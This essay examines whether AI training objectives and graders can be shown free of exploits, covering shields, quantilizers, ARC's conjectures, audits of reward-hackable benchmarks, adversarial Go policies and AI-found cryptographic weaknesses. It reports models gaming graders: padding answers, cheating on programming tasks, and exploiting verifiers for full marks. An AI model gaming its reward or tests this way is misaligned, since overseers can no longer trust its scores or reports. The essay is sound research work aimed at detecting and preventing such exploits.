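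Some of these claims have short proofs that need no enumeration. Suppose the gate allows a request unless one of its blocking rules applies. To prove that certain features are enough for approval, one can point to a condition in each blocking rule that those features violate. The proof is no longer than the list of rules. To prove that certain features are enough for refusal, one must show that no setting of the other features avoids every blocking rule, which has the form of proving a formula unsatisfiable. Arunkumar and colleagues settled both kinds of claim by reasoning about the rules, and their answers agreed with the enumeration in all 124,416 contexts.

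The evidence about training is empirical. The estimates of how often each faulty grader prefers the worse of two explanations come from constructed explanations for 60 contexts. The observations of the models' behaviour during training come from sampled answers, and the final results come from 96 test cases. One grader checked only whether the named features were sufficient, and it preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of comparisons. A model trained on it ended with a grader score of 0.940, but its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached 0.871 on average. The model trained on the faulty grader had learned to pad its answers, in one case naming eight features when three determined the decision.

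That grader caused damage in all ten repetitions on a second software setup, but less than half as much as in the first experiment, and the study did not establish why. An exact reward makes each measurement exact without making it possible to predict what training will find.

We can prove without any training that the padding exploit exists. Naming all ten features is always sufficient, because nothing is left to vary, so this grader awards full marks for it in every context. We could also prove that a better grader has no exploit if it considered only which features an answer names, because a computer can check all 1,024 possible sets of features in each context, or about 127 million combinations in all. A language model that grades the full text can't be checked this way, because its grade can depend on the wording, and nobody can list all wordings. The one such grader in the study did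 no measurable harm in the single training run that used it, which is encouraging but covers only the answers that this run produced.

All of this assumes that a good explanation names the features that determine the gate's decision, and no others. A program extracts those features from the text. Another language model checked its output, but no person did. If the goal is instead to produce explanations that users understand, the exact reward is only another proxy.

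### Taking strategies away

The proofs so far have had to cover a fixed set of strategies. Designers can also shrink the set until a short proof is enough. One way is to use a shield, a program that stands between a system and its surroundings and blocks actions that could lead to disaster.

Suppose the cleaning robot must never run out of power in the corridor, where it would obstruct the fire exit. Each step uses one unit of charge. The shield permits a step only if the remaining charge would be at least the number of steps back to the charging dock. A robot that meets this condition can always step towards the dock, because that lowers both numbers by one. Every permitted step preserves the condition, so a robot that starts with enough charge will never be stranded, whatever its objective and however long it runs.

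Given a list of an environment's states, a computer can work out a shield. It starts with all the states that aren't disasters and removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the remaining states, the shield blocks only the actions that might lead outside the set. The final set is the certificate, and an inspector can check it one action at a time.

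A shield can also make a bad objective safe to use. If it stops the office robot from lifting the rug, the robot can only clean or idle, and the faulty camera's score equals the real value of every strategy still available. The designers don't need to know how bad a hidden mess is, but they must be able to specify which situations are unacceptable and know which actions might lead to them. A shield that only blocks lifting the rug wouldn't stop a robot that could also hide dirt behind the cupboard.

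Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, require even less knowledge of the intended goal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, such as the things a human cleaner might do, and ranks the options by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best one. No option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any nonnegative cost function, the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost under the base distribution.

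This guarantee covers harms that nobody has thought of. If human cleaners sweep dirt behind the cupboard one time in a thousand, a robot that picks from the top half will do so at most two times in a thousand, even if doing so earns a high reward from the camera.

The next table applies the method to the faulty camera, which ranks hiding above cleaning. The base distribution is the earlier base policy, with 90% cleaning, 9% idling and 1% hiding.

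| Top share *q* | Days spent hiding | Days spent cleaning | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (base) | 1% | 90% | 7.15 |
| 50% | 2% | 98% | 7.74 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 6.7 |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | −5 |

With *q* at 50%, the robot does better than the base distribution, even though no score threshold could make this camera safe. With *q* at 1%, it hides the mess every day, and the guarantee still holds because hiding is exactly 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, the maximum the bound allows. How useful the bound is depends on the base distribution and the choice of *q*.

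The guarantee also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step separately. With *q* at 50%, a disaster that takes ten particular steps in a row could then become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. To keep the factor at 2, the system has to rank and pick whole plans. A quantilizer also never discovers a way of cleaning that has no chance of occurring in the base distribution, however good. The guarantee most restricts the strategies a system would need to outdo people by a wide margin.

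### Do striking facts have short explanations?

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, suspects that the most surprising facts about neural networks have short explanations, even though companies don't choose the networks' inner workings to make them easy to inspect. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who argued that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

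The center turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. It concerns circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its input at random, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason, such as flipping every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

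According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation as input. It accepts at least one polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with the property, and rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits.

If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most theorists don't believe. A circuit can flip its last *n* bits unless its first *n* bits satisfy some formula. Such a circuit has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. The 99% lets the verifier wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property.

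The verifier cannot avoid some mistakes. A circuit that ignores its first *n* bits and scrambles the rest has the property by luck, with a probability of about 37%. The verifier has to accept all the lucky circuits, and since only luck separates them from the unlucky ones, it will presumably accept many of those too. An explanation that the verifier accepts is therefore a good reason to believe a universal claim, but it is not a certificate. For an objective, the verifier could accept a convincing explanation even though an exploit exists.

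The conjecture still appears to be open. The center thinks that even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version for neural networks. They worked out when wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as the argument about coincidences requires. For this to happen, the function that each unit applies to its input has to average zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function doesn't meet this condition unless one subtracts a constant from it. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false,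 inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has mostly pursued a related aim, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. The center reported methods that compete with sampling for networks with random weights, but only partial progress on trained networks.

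An average like this is much weaker than a universal claim. If one strategy in 10¹⁸ is an exploit and a robot has 2³⁰⁰ strategies, it has about 10⁷² exploits, and training might find one. The center's plan allows for this by searching for the inputs on which catastrophes are most likely and training the system on those.

Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the program can succeed. One difficulty is that some regularities have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what people write. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given, but if it also took as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it would miss a model that is deceiving its trainers. In 2026 a researcher at the center replied in the comments that only facts about the outside world should now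 count as given, and that everything the network computes from them needs an explanation. The researcher hopes that a network with a trillion parameters will have an explanation of about a trillion parameters. That would be short compared with the number of possible inputs, but too long for a person to read.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center's researchers don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. In the worst case, a finished network's structure might be hidden in the same way, so the center wants to record that structure as it forms during training.

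Even with a complete explanation of a network, we would still need to decide what to check it for. The plan calls for a mathematically defined function that rates outputs or states of the world, however slow it is to compute. The essay describes this as the most neglected part of the center's research.

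## What does a failed search for exploits show?

Few objectives in use have a short proof of safety, so companies have an attacker (a person or an AI system) search for exploits instead. If the attacker finds none, either the objective has no exploit or the attacker missed one.

### Refutation and evidence

Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a computer system is insecure, but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. As a result, nobody can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary for security. Suppose an engineer claims that every safe objective needs a grader that runs on its own computer. Refuting this would require a safe objective whose grader shares a computer with the system it scores, but nobody can observe that an objective is safe. By contrast, a single exploit would refute the claim that a separate computer is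 *enough*. Herley says that security advice can therefore only ratchet upward, because people add a precaution when they learn of a new attack, but no observation can show that an old one is safe to drop.

The philosopher Karl Popper similarly held that experiments can refute a universal scientific law but never verify it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) applies this view to security claims, and predicts that they will improve as people find counterexamples and revise them. Popper also denied that passing tests makes a law more probable. That is hard to accept for an objective, because a search is more likely to fail if there is no exploit than if there is one. A failed search is therefore some evidence that no exploit exists, and someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how strong that evidence is.

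Suppose half of 200 objectives have an exploit, and a search finds an exploit 90% of the time when there is one. The search succeeds on 90 objectives and fails on the other 110, 10 of which have an exploit. After a failed search, the chance that an exploit exists is 10 in 110, or 9%. If the search finds an exploit only 30% of the time when there is one, it fails on 170 objectives, 70 of which have an exploit, and the chance is 41%.

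A failed search multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the probability that the search would find an exploit if there were one. The resulting odds also depend on how likely an exploit was before the search.

| Chance of an exploit before the search | After failure, if *d* is 30% | After failure, if *d* is 90% | After failure, if *d* is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
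| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% | 8% |

If an exploit is as likely as not to exist, two failed searches with a *d* of 90% would bring the chance down to 1%, but only if they miss exploits independently. Attackers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If one exploit in five is of a kind that no available attacker would think of, the odds of an exploit never fall below one to five, a chance of 17%, however many searches fail.

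Measuring *d* is hard because nobody has a list of the exploits that a search missed, but one option is to plant some. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty graders and counted how many answers an automatic search had to submit before it found a wrong one that earned full marks. Two answers were enough in 94 of 100 trials with an arithmetic grader. But the faults were common programming mistakes, and the search drew on a pool of answers full of exploits. An attacker could easily pass this test and still miss a subtle flaw in a real grader.

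### Why random tests mislead

A company could also try strategies at random instead of using an attacker. If *k* of *N* strategies are exploits, each random try finds one with probability *k*/*N*, so finding one takes *N*/*k* tries on average. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) notes this for attacks on AI systems.

Suppose that the office robot with the repaired camera can also sweep dirt behind the cupboard. One plan in a million does this and scores 9, and no other plan scores above 8. An inspector who runs 10,000 random plans has only a 1% chance of seeing the exploit. If none of those plans does any harm, that is good evidence that a random plan is harmless. But a robot that tries three million random plans and keeps the one with the highest score has a 95% chance of finding the exploit, and will then use it every day.

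As Yao points out, an optimizer seeks out the rare cases that random tests miss. Training can also find exploits faster than blind trial, because an answer that earns a few undeserved points shifts the system towards similar answers, some of which earn more.

Ray's experiments show this concentration on a small scale. A simple program kept the answers that the faulty arithmetic grader scored highest, varied them and submitted them again. The final answers earned an average of 0.967 points out of 1, but a stricter grader accepted only 15.4% of them. Since exploits were common from the start, the experiment gives little evidence about how fast training would find a rare one.

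The system itself also keeps searching for exploits after the auditors have stopped. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 20 long programming tasks. Before release, an AI attacker looked for ways to cheat, and people revised the tasks where it found any. Models then made 1,300 attempts at the finished tasks, and in 13.8% of those attempts (about 180) they tried to get around the intended work. They didn't necessarily succeed, but each of these attempts was a further search for exploits that nobody had requested.

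### Two attackers on the same tasks

Giving the same objectives to a stronger attacker is another way to learn what a search misses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. In each task, a model reads a description of the problem and writes a patch, or set of changes to the program, and a set of tests grades the patch. An exploit is a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. Rajan ran the patches to confirm that their behavior differed, because some apparent exploits turned out to be correct solutions.

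The weaker attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, could propose up to three patches per task and exploited 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Rajan then ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the same instructions and tests. It exploited 28, 29 and 28 tasks, an average of 57.8%.

A company with only the weaker attacker might have approved the 38 tasks that attacker failed to exploit. But the stronger attacker exploited 35 tasks across its three runs. The weaker attacker had exploited at most 11 of these, so at least 24 of the 38 had an exploit.

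The weaker attacker therefore succeeded on at most 11 of 35 exploitable tasks, or 31%, much like the weaker search in the calculation above. If those 35 are all the exploitable tasks, 71% of the tasks had an exploit, and the weaker attacker's failure on a task lowered the probability of an exploit there only to 63%. Someone who started at even odds and believed that this attacker would find 90% of exploits would have put that probability at 9% after the same failure.

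The stronger attacker's failures were not reliable evidence that a task was safe either. Rajan's counts imply that it exploited 21 tasks in all three runs, 8 in exactly two and 6 in only one. After any single run, 20 or 21 tasks looked safe, but the other two runs together exploited about a third of those. All three runs used the same model and instructions, so the differences between them were due to chance.

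Both attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which a system in training would not see. When Rajan withheld those lines from the stronger attacker, its rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference solution and still be acceptable. If we count only differences on inputs that the task itself describes, the rates drop to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. The tasks came from only two software projects, so we should not apply any of these percentages to other graders. But the stronger attacker found more than twice as many exploits by either count, so a report of "22.4% exploitable" means little unless it names the attacker.

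### Looking for the wrong kind of exploit

A search can also fail because the attacker looks for the wrong kind of exploit. Rajan set an AI attacker on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters. It had up to an hour for each task and exploited none of the 61 that it finished. In a much simpler test on 40 of the tasks, Rajan then spoiled the correct results in various ways and gave them to the graders. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. The AI attacker had finished four of those five tasks without exploiting them. It had been looking for ways to avoid the work, and it missed graders that were too tolerant or didn't read part of the answer.

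*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found a similar gap in two benchmarks that test models on everyday apps and office software. Abrich edited correct runs, and in 261 cases the edit left out part of the requested work or made it wrong. The graders passed only 9 of these, all harmless because the software had filled in the right value by default. An auditor who ran only this test would have reported no exploits.

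Other edits left the requested work intact and added a change nobody asked for, such as a second copy of a payment request. AppWorld's graders passed 6 of the 15 runs in which the repeated step altered stored data. WorkArena's grader, when called once at the end, passed all 36 runs that Abrich could check. Many audits check whether adding an exploit changes the score, and they would miss these cases because the edited run scores the same as the correct one. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts don't measure how often such gaps occur in general.

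Sometimes a search finds no exploits without properly testing the grader. Ray submitted 80 faulty answers to an open-source program that checks whether data has the right structure. The program couldn't read their format, so it rejected all 80 before checking for the faults Ray had put in. An auditor who reported only the number of exploits would have given the program a perfect score.

### Searching again after a repair

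When a search does find an exploit, the designers usually repair the grader and try the exploit again. If it no longer works, they have ruled out one strategy.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how little failed attacks can reveal about whether a benchmark still has exploits. The researchers ran an AI attacker they had built, BenchJack, on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. It found 219 flaws and earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks afresh, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Those four had sounder designs, such as keeping the grader well apart from the system it was scoring. Three rounds of search and repair brought their rates below 10%, and two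 of them reached zero. A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, and the earlier comparison of two attackers is a reason to try another attacker too.

Results in software security are similar. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's code to stop an AI attacker, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker then read the repair and found a way around it. The rounds are not independent, because they belong to a smaller number of continuing contests.

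If old exploits are a poor test of a new grader, designers have to keep searching for new ones before the strongest attackers exist. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes making up for an attacker's weakness by letting it read the grader's code. Repairs based on what it finds are meant to also stop a stronger attacker that can't read the code.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of this method. Each grader was first moved into a separate workspace that the system could not alter. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, which could see the grader's code, then attacked the grader and repaired it after each success, until the attacks failed or 15 rounds had passed. Afterwards, stronger models attacked the graders of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model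 carries out by typing commands. The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 got full marks by using an exploit.

| State of the graders | Attacker cannot read the grader | Attacker can read the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% |
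| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs helped, even though a weaker model made them. Honest attempts still succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% at the start. But most attempts by an attacker that could read the code also still succeeded. Anyone who measured only the middle column would have missed this and thought the graders were close to safe. After the fifth round, the middle column hardly changes while the right-hand column keeps falling, so the repairs were still removing exploits that the less informed attacker seldom found.

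A system in training usually can't read its grader, which is a reason for a designer to go by the middle column. But such a system may make many thousands of attempts and learn from the score of each, while the attackers in this test had three attempts per task. Across this collection and two others, Opus 5 had originally exploited 295 tasks without reading the graders, and after the repairs it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence about any one grader, because an attacker with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

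Zeng and colleagues also gave the attackers a list of publicly known exploits. The list raised Opus 5's success rate against the original graders to 95.4%. Once the graders were in a separate workspace, the list lowered its success rate from 30.1% to 18.3%, perhaps because Opus 5 used its attempts on exploits that no longer worked. Replaying known exploits against the separated graders would therefore have made them look safer than they were.

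When the weaker model had no access to the code, an Opus 5 that could read the finished graders exploited them in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 63.1% when the weaker model had access. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence when the designers have given the attacker every advantage they can.

Repairs can also make a grader too strict. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the checks that protect honest solutions, the informed attacker's success rate fell further, to 57.5%, but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time. This is an example of Herley's ratchet, since each new precaution also makes it harder for honest solutions to pass.

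### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

The board game Go offers a longer history of searching for exploits and repairing them. KataGo is a free program that learned Go by playing against itself, and by 2022 it was far stronger than any human. As in the poker example, an exploit is an opponent that beats it. Its self-play was also a search for exploits, because KataGo learned from whatever beat it.

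Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet it loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to save from capture. Human experts have used the same strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

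This was the group's second exploit. In the first, KataGo ended the game too early and lost on points. The researchers blocked that exploit with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then ran the same kind of search again and found the ring trick.

Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute perfect play or to bound how well any opponent could do, as can be done in the simpler form of poker. Nobody had therefore thought KataGo was unbeatable, but it was surprising that such a large weakness had survived so much practice. KataGo had practised against opponents that play as it does, and they probably never tried anything so odd. KataGo was strong in ordinary games, but that was almost no evidence of how it would do against the worst opponent it could meet.

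Go is also an unusually good place to attempt a defence because the rules allow few moves at a time, the program is much better than people, and the attack was already known. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But after training further against the improved program, that attacker won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% of the computation that the defence had used.

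Tseng and colleagues then alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. They also built a program on a different type of neural network, in case the network's design caused the weakness, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games against it.

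The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions before each move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Another attacker, from the last of the nine rounds, won 42% even when the program examined 65,536. Examining more positions helped much less against this second attacker, so the 4% would have been a poor guide to the program's safety.

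Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* considers what happens if one repair can remove a whole family of exploits. The defender then needs to discover only one exploit in each family, and the search can finish much sooner. A human beginner at Go who has had the ring trick explained can defend against all its forms. The trained programs learned to beat the versions they had trained against but apparently couldn't defend against every form, so their success was weak evidence that they would beat the next version.

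Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds of attack and defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so they recommend finding ways to produce varied attackers with less computation.

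### Ciphers that nobody has broken

Cryptographers have the most experience of relying on failed searches. Wei Dai, comparing cryptography with AI safety, writes that they accept a cipher, a method of scrambling messages, because many people have tried to break it and failed. Many ciphers also have a "security proof", but this usually shows only that breaking the cipher would mean solving another problem, such as factoring large numbers. People believe that problem is hard because many have tried to solve it quickly and failed.

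A proof of this kind also covers only the attacks that its model includes. In the 1990s the US standards agency NIST held an open contest to choose the cipher now known as AES. One candidate, DFC, came with a proof that it resisted certain attacks. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of DFC. Its designers agreed that the cipher had to be secure without the part that the proof relied on, and that such proofs are no cure-all, but they still thought the proof had some value. On that view, proofs and failed attacks complement each other, because the proof rules out every attack of a known kind and the attackers look for kinds that it left out.

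We have good reasons to trust a well-studied cipher more than a grader that has passed an audit. The cipher stays the same for decades, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure, while each repair to a grader creates a new version that nobody has attacked yet. Researchers in many places also attack ciphers with different methods, and breaking a famous one greatly advances a researcher's career.

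Researchers also attack weakened versions of a cipher. The AES-128 cipher repeats the same scrambling steps for ten rounds, and researchers who can't break all ten try to break fewer. The number they break shows roughly how much margin is left. The closest equivalent in an audit of graders is to let the attacker read the grader's code. If the attacker still fails, the grader has some margin against attackers that can't read the code.

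Both kinds of evidence changed in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, had improved an attack on a reduced version of AES and significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The reduced version of AES had seven rounds, and the work on HAWK took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected systems in use. HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST process meant to find weak designs before anyone depends on them.

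The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is replacing its older public-key methods with "post-quantum" ones, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on newer mathematical problems. In the best case, Green wrote, AI attackers will give people real confidence in the problems that survive, but the worry is that the attackers might undermine all of the problems.

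On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods. They say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

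So some widely used cryptography had kept its reputation through every public attack until a new kind of attacker came along. The failed attacks showed what attackers of that time could find, but people had treated them as evidence of what weaknesses existed. In the earlier calculation, the value of *d* that seemed right for a whole field of experts was too high for these weaknesses. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which also suggests that such discoveries can come close together once attackers reach a certain strength, although it's unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones.

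This doesn't discredit the practice of trusting systems that have survived attack. The joint statement defends it on the grounds that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and another such attempt revealed the weaknesses. But earlier failed attacks now count for less, and the post-quantum standards have to build up a record against the new attackers. The claim that the recent findings don't affect those standards is weaker than the claim that the same models attacked them at length and failed.

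Secrecy also weakens the evidence. For some time before the announcement, the companies and the US government knew of weaknesses while the public record still showed only failed attacks. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their research on cryptography. If the companies complied, a year without new reported breaks would be less reassuring, because a lack of reports is evidence of safety only when capable people are searching and would tell others what they found.

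Objectives routinely face stronger attackers. A cipher may be used for decades before a stronger attacker appears, but each time a company trains a new model on an old grader, that model may be better at finding exploits than anything used in the audit. Users of the affected cryptography can at least move to a replacement that many people have already studied, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Grader designers seldom have a well-tested replacement ready.

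## Is one exploit always easy to recognize?

A single strategy should be enough to refute the claim that an objective is safe, but only if the attacker can describe it briefly and others can quickly check that it scores well and does harm. The score is usually easy to check because the grader computes it, but the harm can be much harder to establish.

### Christiano's challenge

In the comments under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Christiano argued that people can easily confirm a correct report of a security flaw. He asked Wentworth for an example of software with a flaw that is really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Such an example would matter more than the halting problem, because Christiano's plan is for AI systems to find the flaws and for people to confirm them.

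Wentworth replied that we would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Anyone who presented one would have trouble convincing others that it was one, so Christiano not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. For indirect evidence, Wentworth suggested looking at juries and at the obfuscated C code competition, in which programmers try to write programs that are hard to understand. He argued that because juries are notoriously unreliable, there must be cases in which one lawyer correctly points out a hole in the other's argument and a typical juror can't verify it.

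Another commenter thought the jury example was weak. Juries might err because the court failed to explain the criteria for a verdict, because the jurors ignored those criteria, or because they tried to apply them and failed. Only the last reason supports Wentworth's point, and the commenter guessed that it was the least important. A jury can also reach the wrong verdict because a lawyer never made the right argument, even though the jurors might have followed it.

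Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. Even if nobody would notice a flaw that is impossible to confirm, people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only experts can follow. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found them fairly easy for laypeople to recognize once someone explained the trick. In software, if Alice can't get anyone to follow her reasoning about a flaw, she can also show she was right by attacking the system.

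This reply is strong for software, where a successful attack is usually hard to deny. It is weaker when the harm appears slowly or people disagree about whether it is harm. Even a software flaw can be hard to demonstrate. One commenter recalled knowing exactly what a bug was but being unable to write a test that reproduced it reliably.

### What it takes to confirm a reported flaw

Security researchers have measured how often people can reproduce reported flaws, which comes close to the test Christiano proposed. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to reproduce 368 memory errors, which can let an attacker crash a program or break into a system. Using all the public information about each flaw and some common sense, experienced analysts reproduced 54.9% of them. Extensive debugging raised the figure to 95.9%.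 The experiments took 3,600 hours, or almost ten hours per flaw.

Much of that time went into recovering missing information. For about a quarter of the flaws, the reports didn't explain how to trigger them. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with 150 flaws that had published demonstrations. Eight security experts could reproduce only 28% directly. Combining several reports and asking a language model to fill in the gaps raised this to 78.7%, which still left 32 flaws that nobody reproduced.

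AI systems now do some of this work cheaply. The agents in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) use a public description of a flaw to write and run an attack. They reproduced 82.9% of the flaws in one collection and 54.3% in another. The system in *NICE* (2026) produced valid reproductions of 60 out of 110 flaws. Each attempt cost $0.73 and took 62 minutes on average. An automatic evaluator checked the results, and the researchers found a meaningful reproduction in each of the 12 successful cases they reviewed by hand.

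These results support Christiano's claim about complete demonstrations. Once there is a recipe that anyone can run, the flaw is easy to confirm. But a report without a recipe isn't yet a witness, and someone who fails to reproduce the flaw can't tell whether the report is false or only incomplete. Mu and colleagues mention a Facebook user who reported a flaw that let attackers post on anyone's timeline. Engineers ignored the report because it lacked detail, until the flaw was demonstrated on the chief executive's timeline.

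Wentworth's objection still partly holds, because these collections are less likely to include a flaw that nobody could confirm. An attacker who finds an exploit in an objective should therefore provide everything needed to repeat it, including the version of the grader and the starting conditions.

### Mistaken exploits and mistaken repairs

An attacker can also report an exploit that isn't one. In Rajan's audit of programming tasks, when the attacker saw none of the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) matched that solution apart from trivial differences in the code. The attacker had labelled one of them a "minimal true fix". When it could see part of the reference solution and was told to avoid it, 6 of 141 matched.

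If a correct fix is short, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often that fix. The model may also have memorized some solutions, because the tasks are public. Either way, a designer who accepted the attacker's patches as exploits would be changing graders that had scored them correctly, and might teach a system to avoid correct answers.

Repairs have the same problem. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had a wrong import path, for example, and one contradicted the documented behaviour of the function it tested.

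Rajan then discarded tests that failed on the reference solution and asked an AI judge whether the remaining tests blocked the exploits. Of the judge's yes answers, 42 could be checked by running the code, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong. In all 16, the new test accepted both the exploit and the correct solution. In a separate run without the discarding step, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were fixed, but running the code confirmed only one.

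The judge was wrong about whether tests block exploits, which can be checked quickly by running each test on the exploit and on the correct solution. Rajan's results are therefore evidence against letting a model judge by reading when it could run the code, but they don't show that these exploits were inherently hard to recognize. Running the code also requires care. One of Rajan's own scripts had applied only the parts of a patch that fit, then run the tests without reporting an error.

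A larger difficulty is that this method needs a correct solution for comparison, and most objectives don't come with one. Even an accurate demonstration of what a strategy does may not show whether it is harmful.

### Harm that takes a long time to appear

Suppose the cleaning robot empties its dirty water behind the skirting board every evening, and after a year the floor rots. This strategy takes one sentence to describe and earns excellent scores in the first week, but an evaluator would have to wait or simulate a year to see the harm.

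When an exploit does damage, the cause may be unclear. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. Even after the product fails, a worker can't tell whether their own part was sound, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

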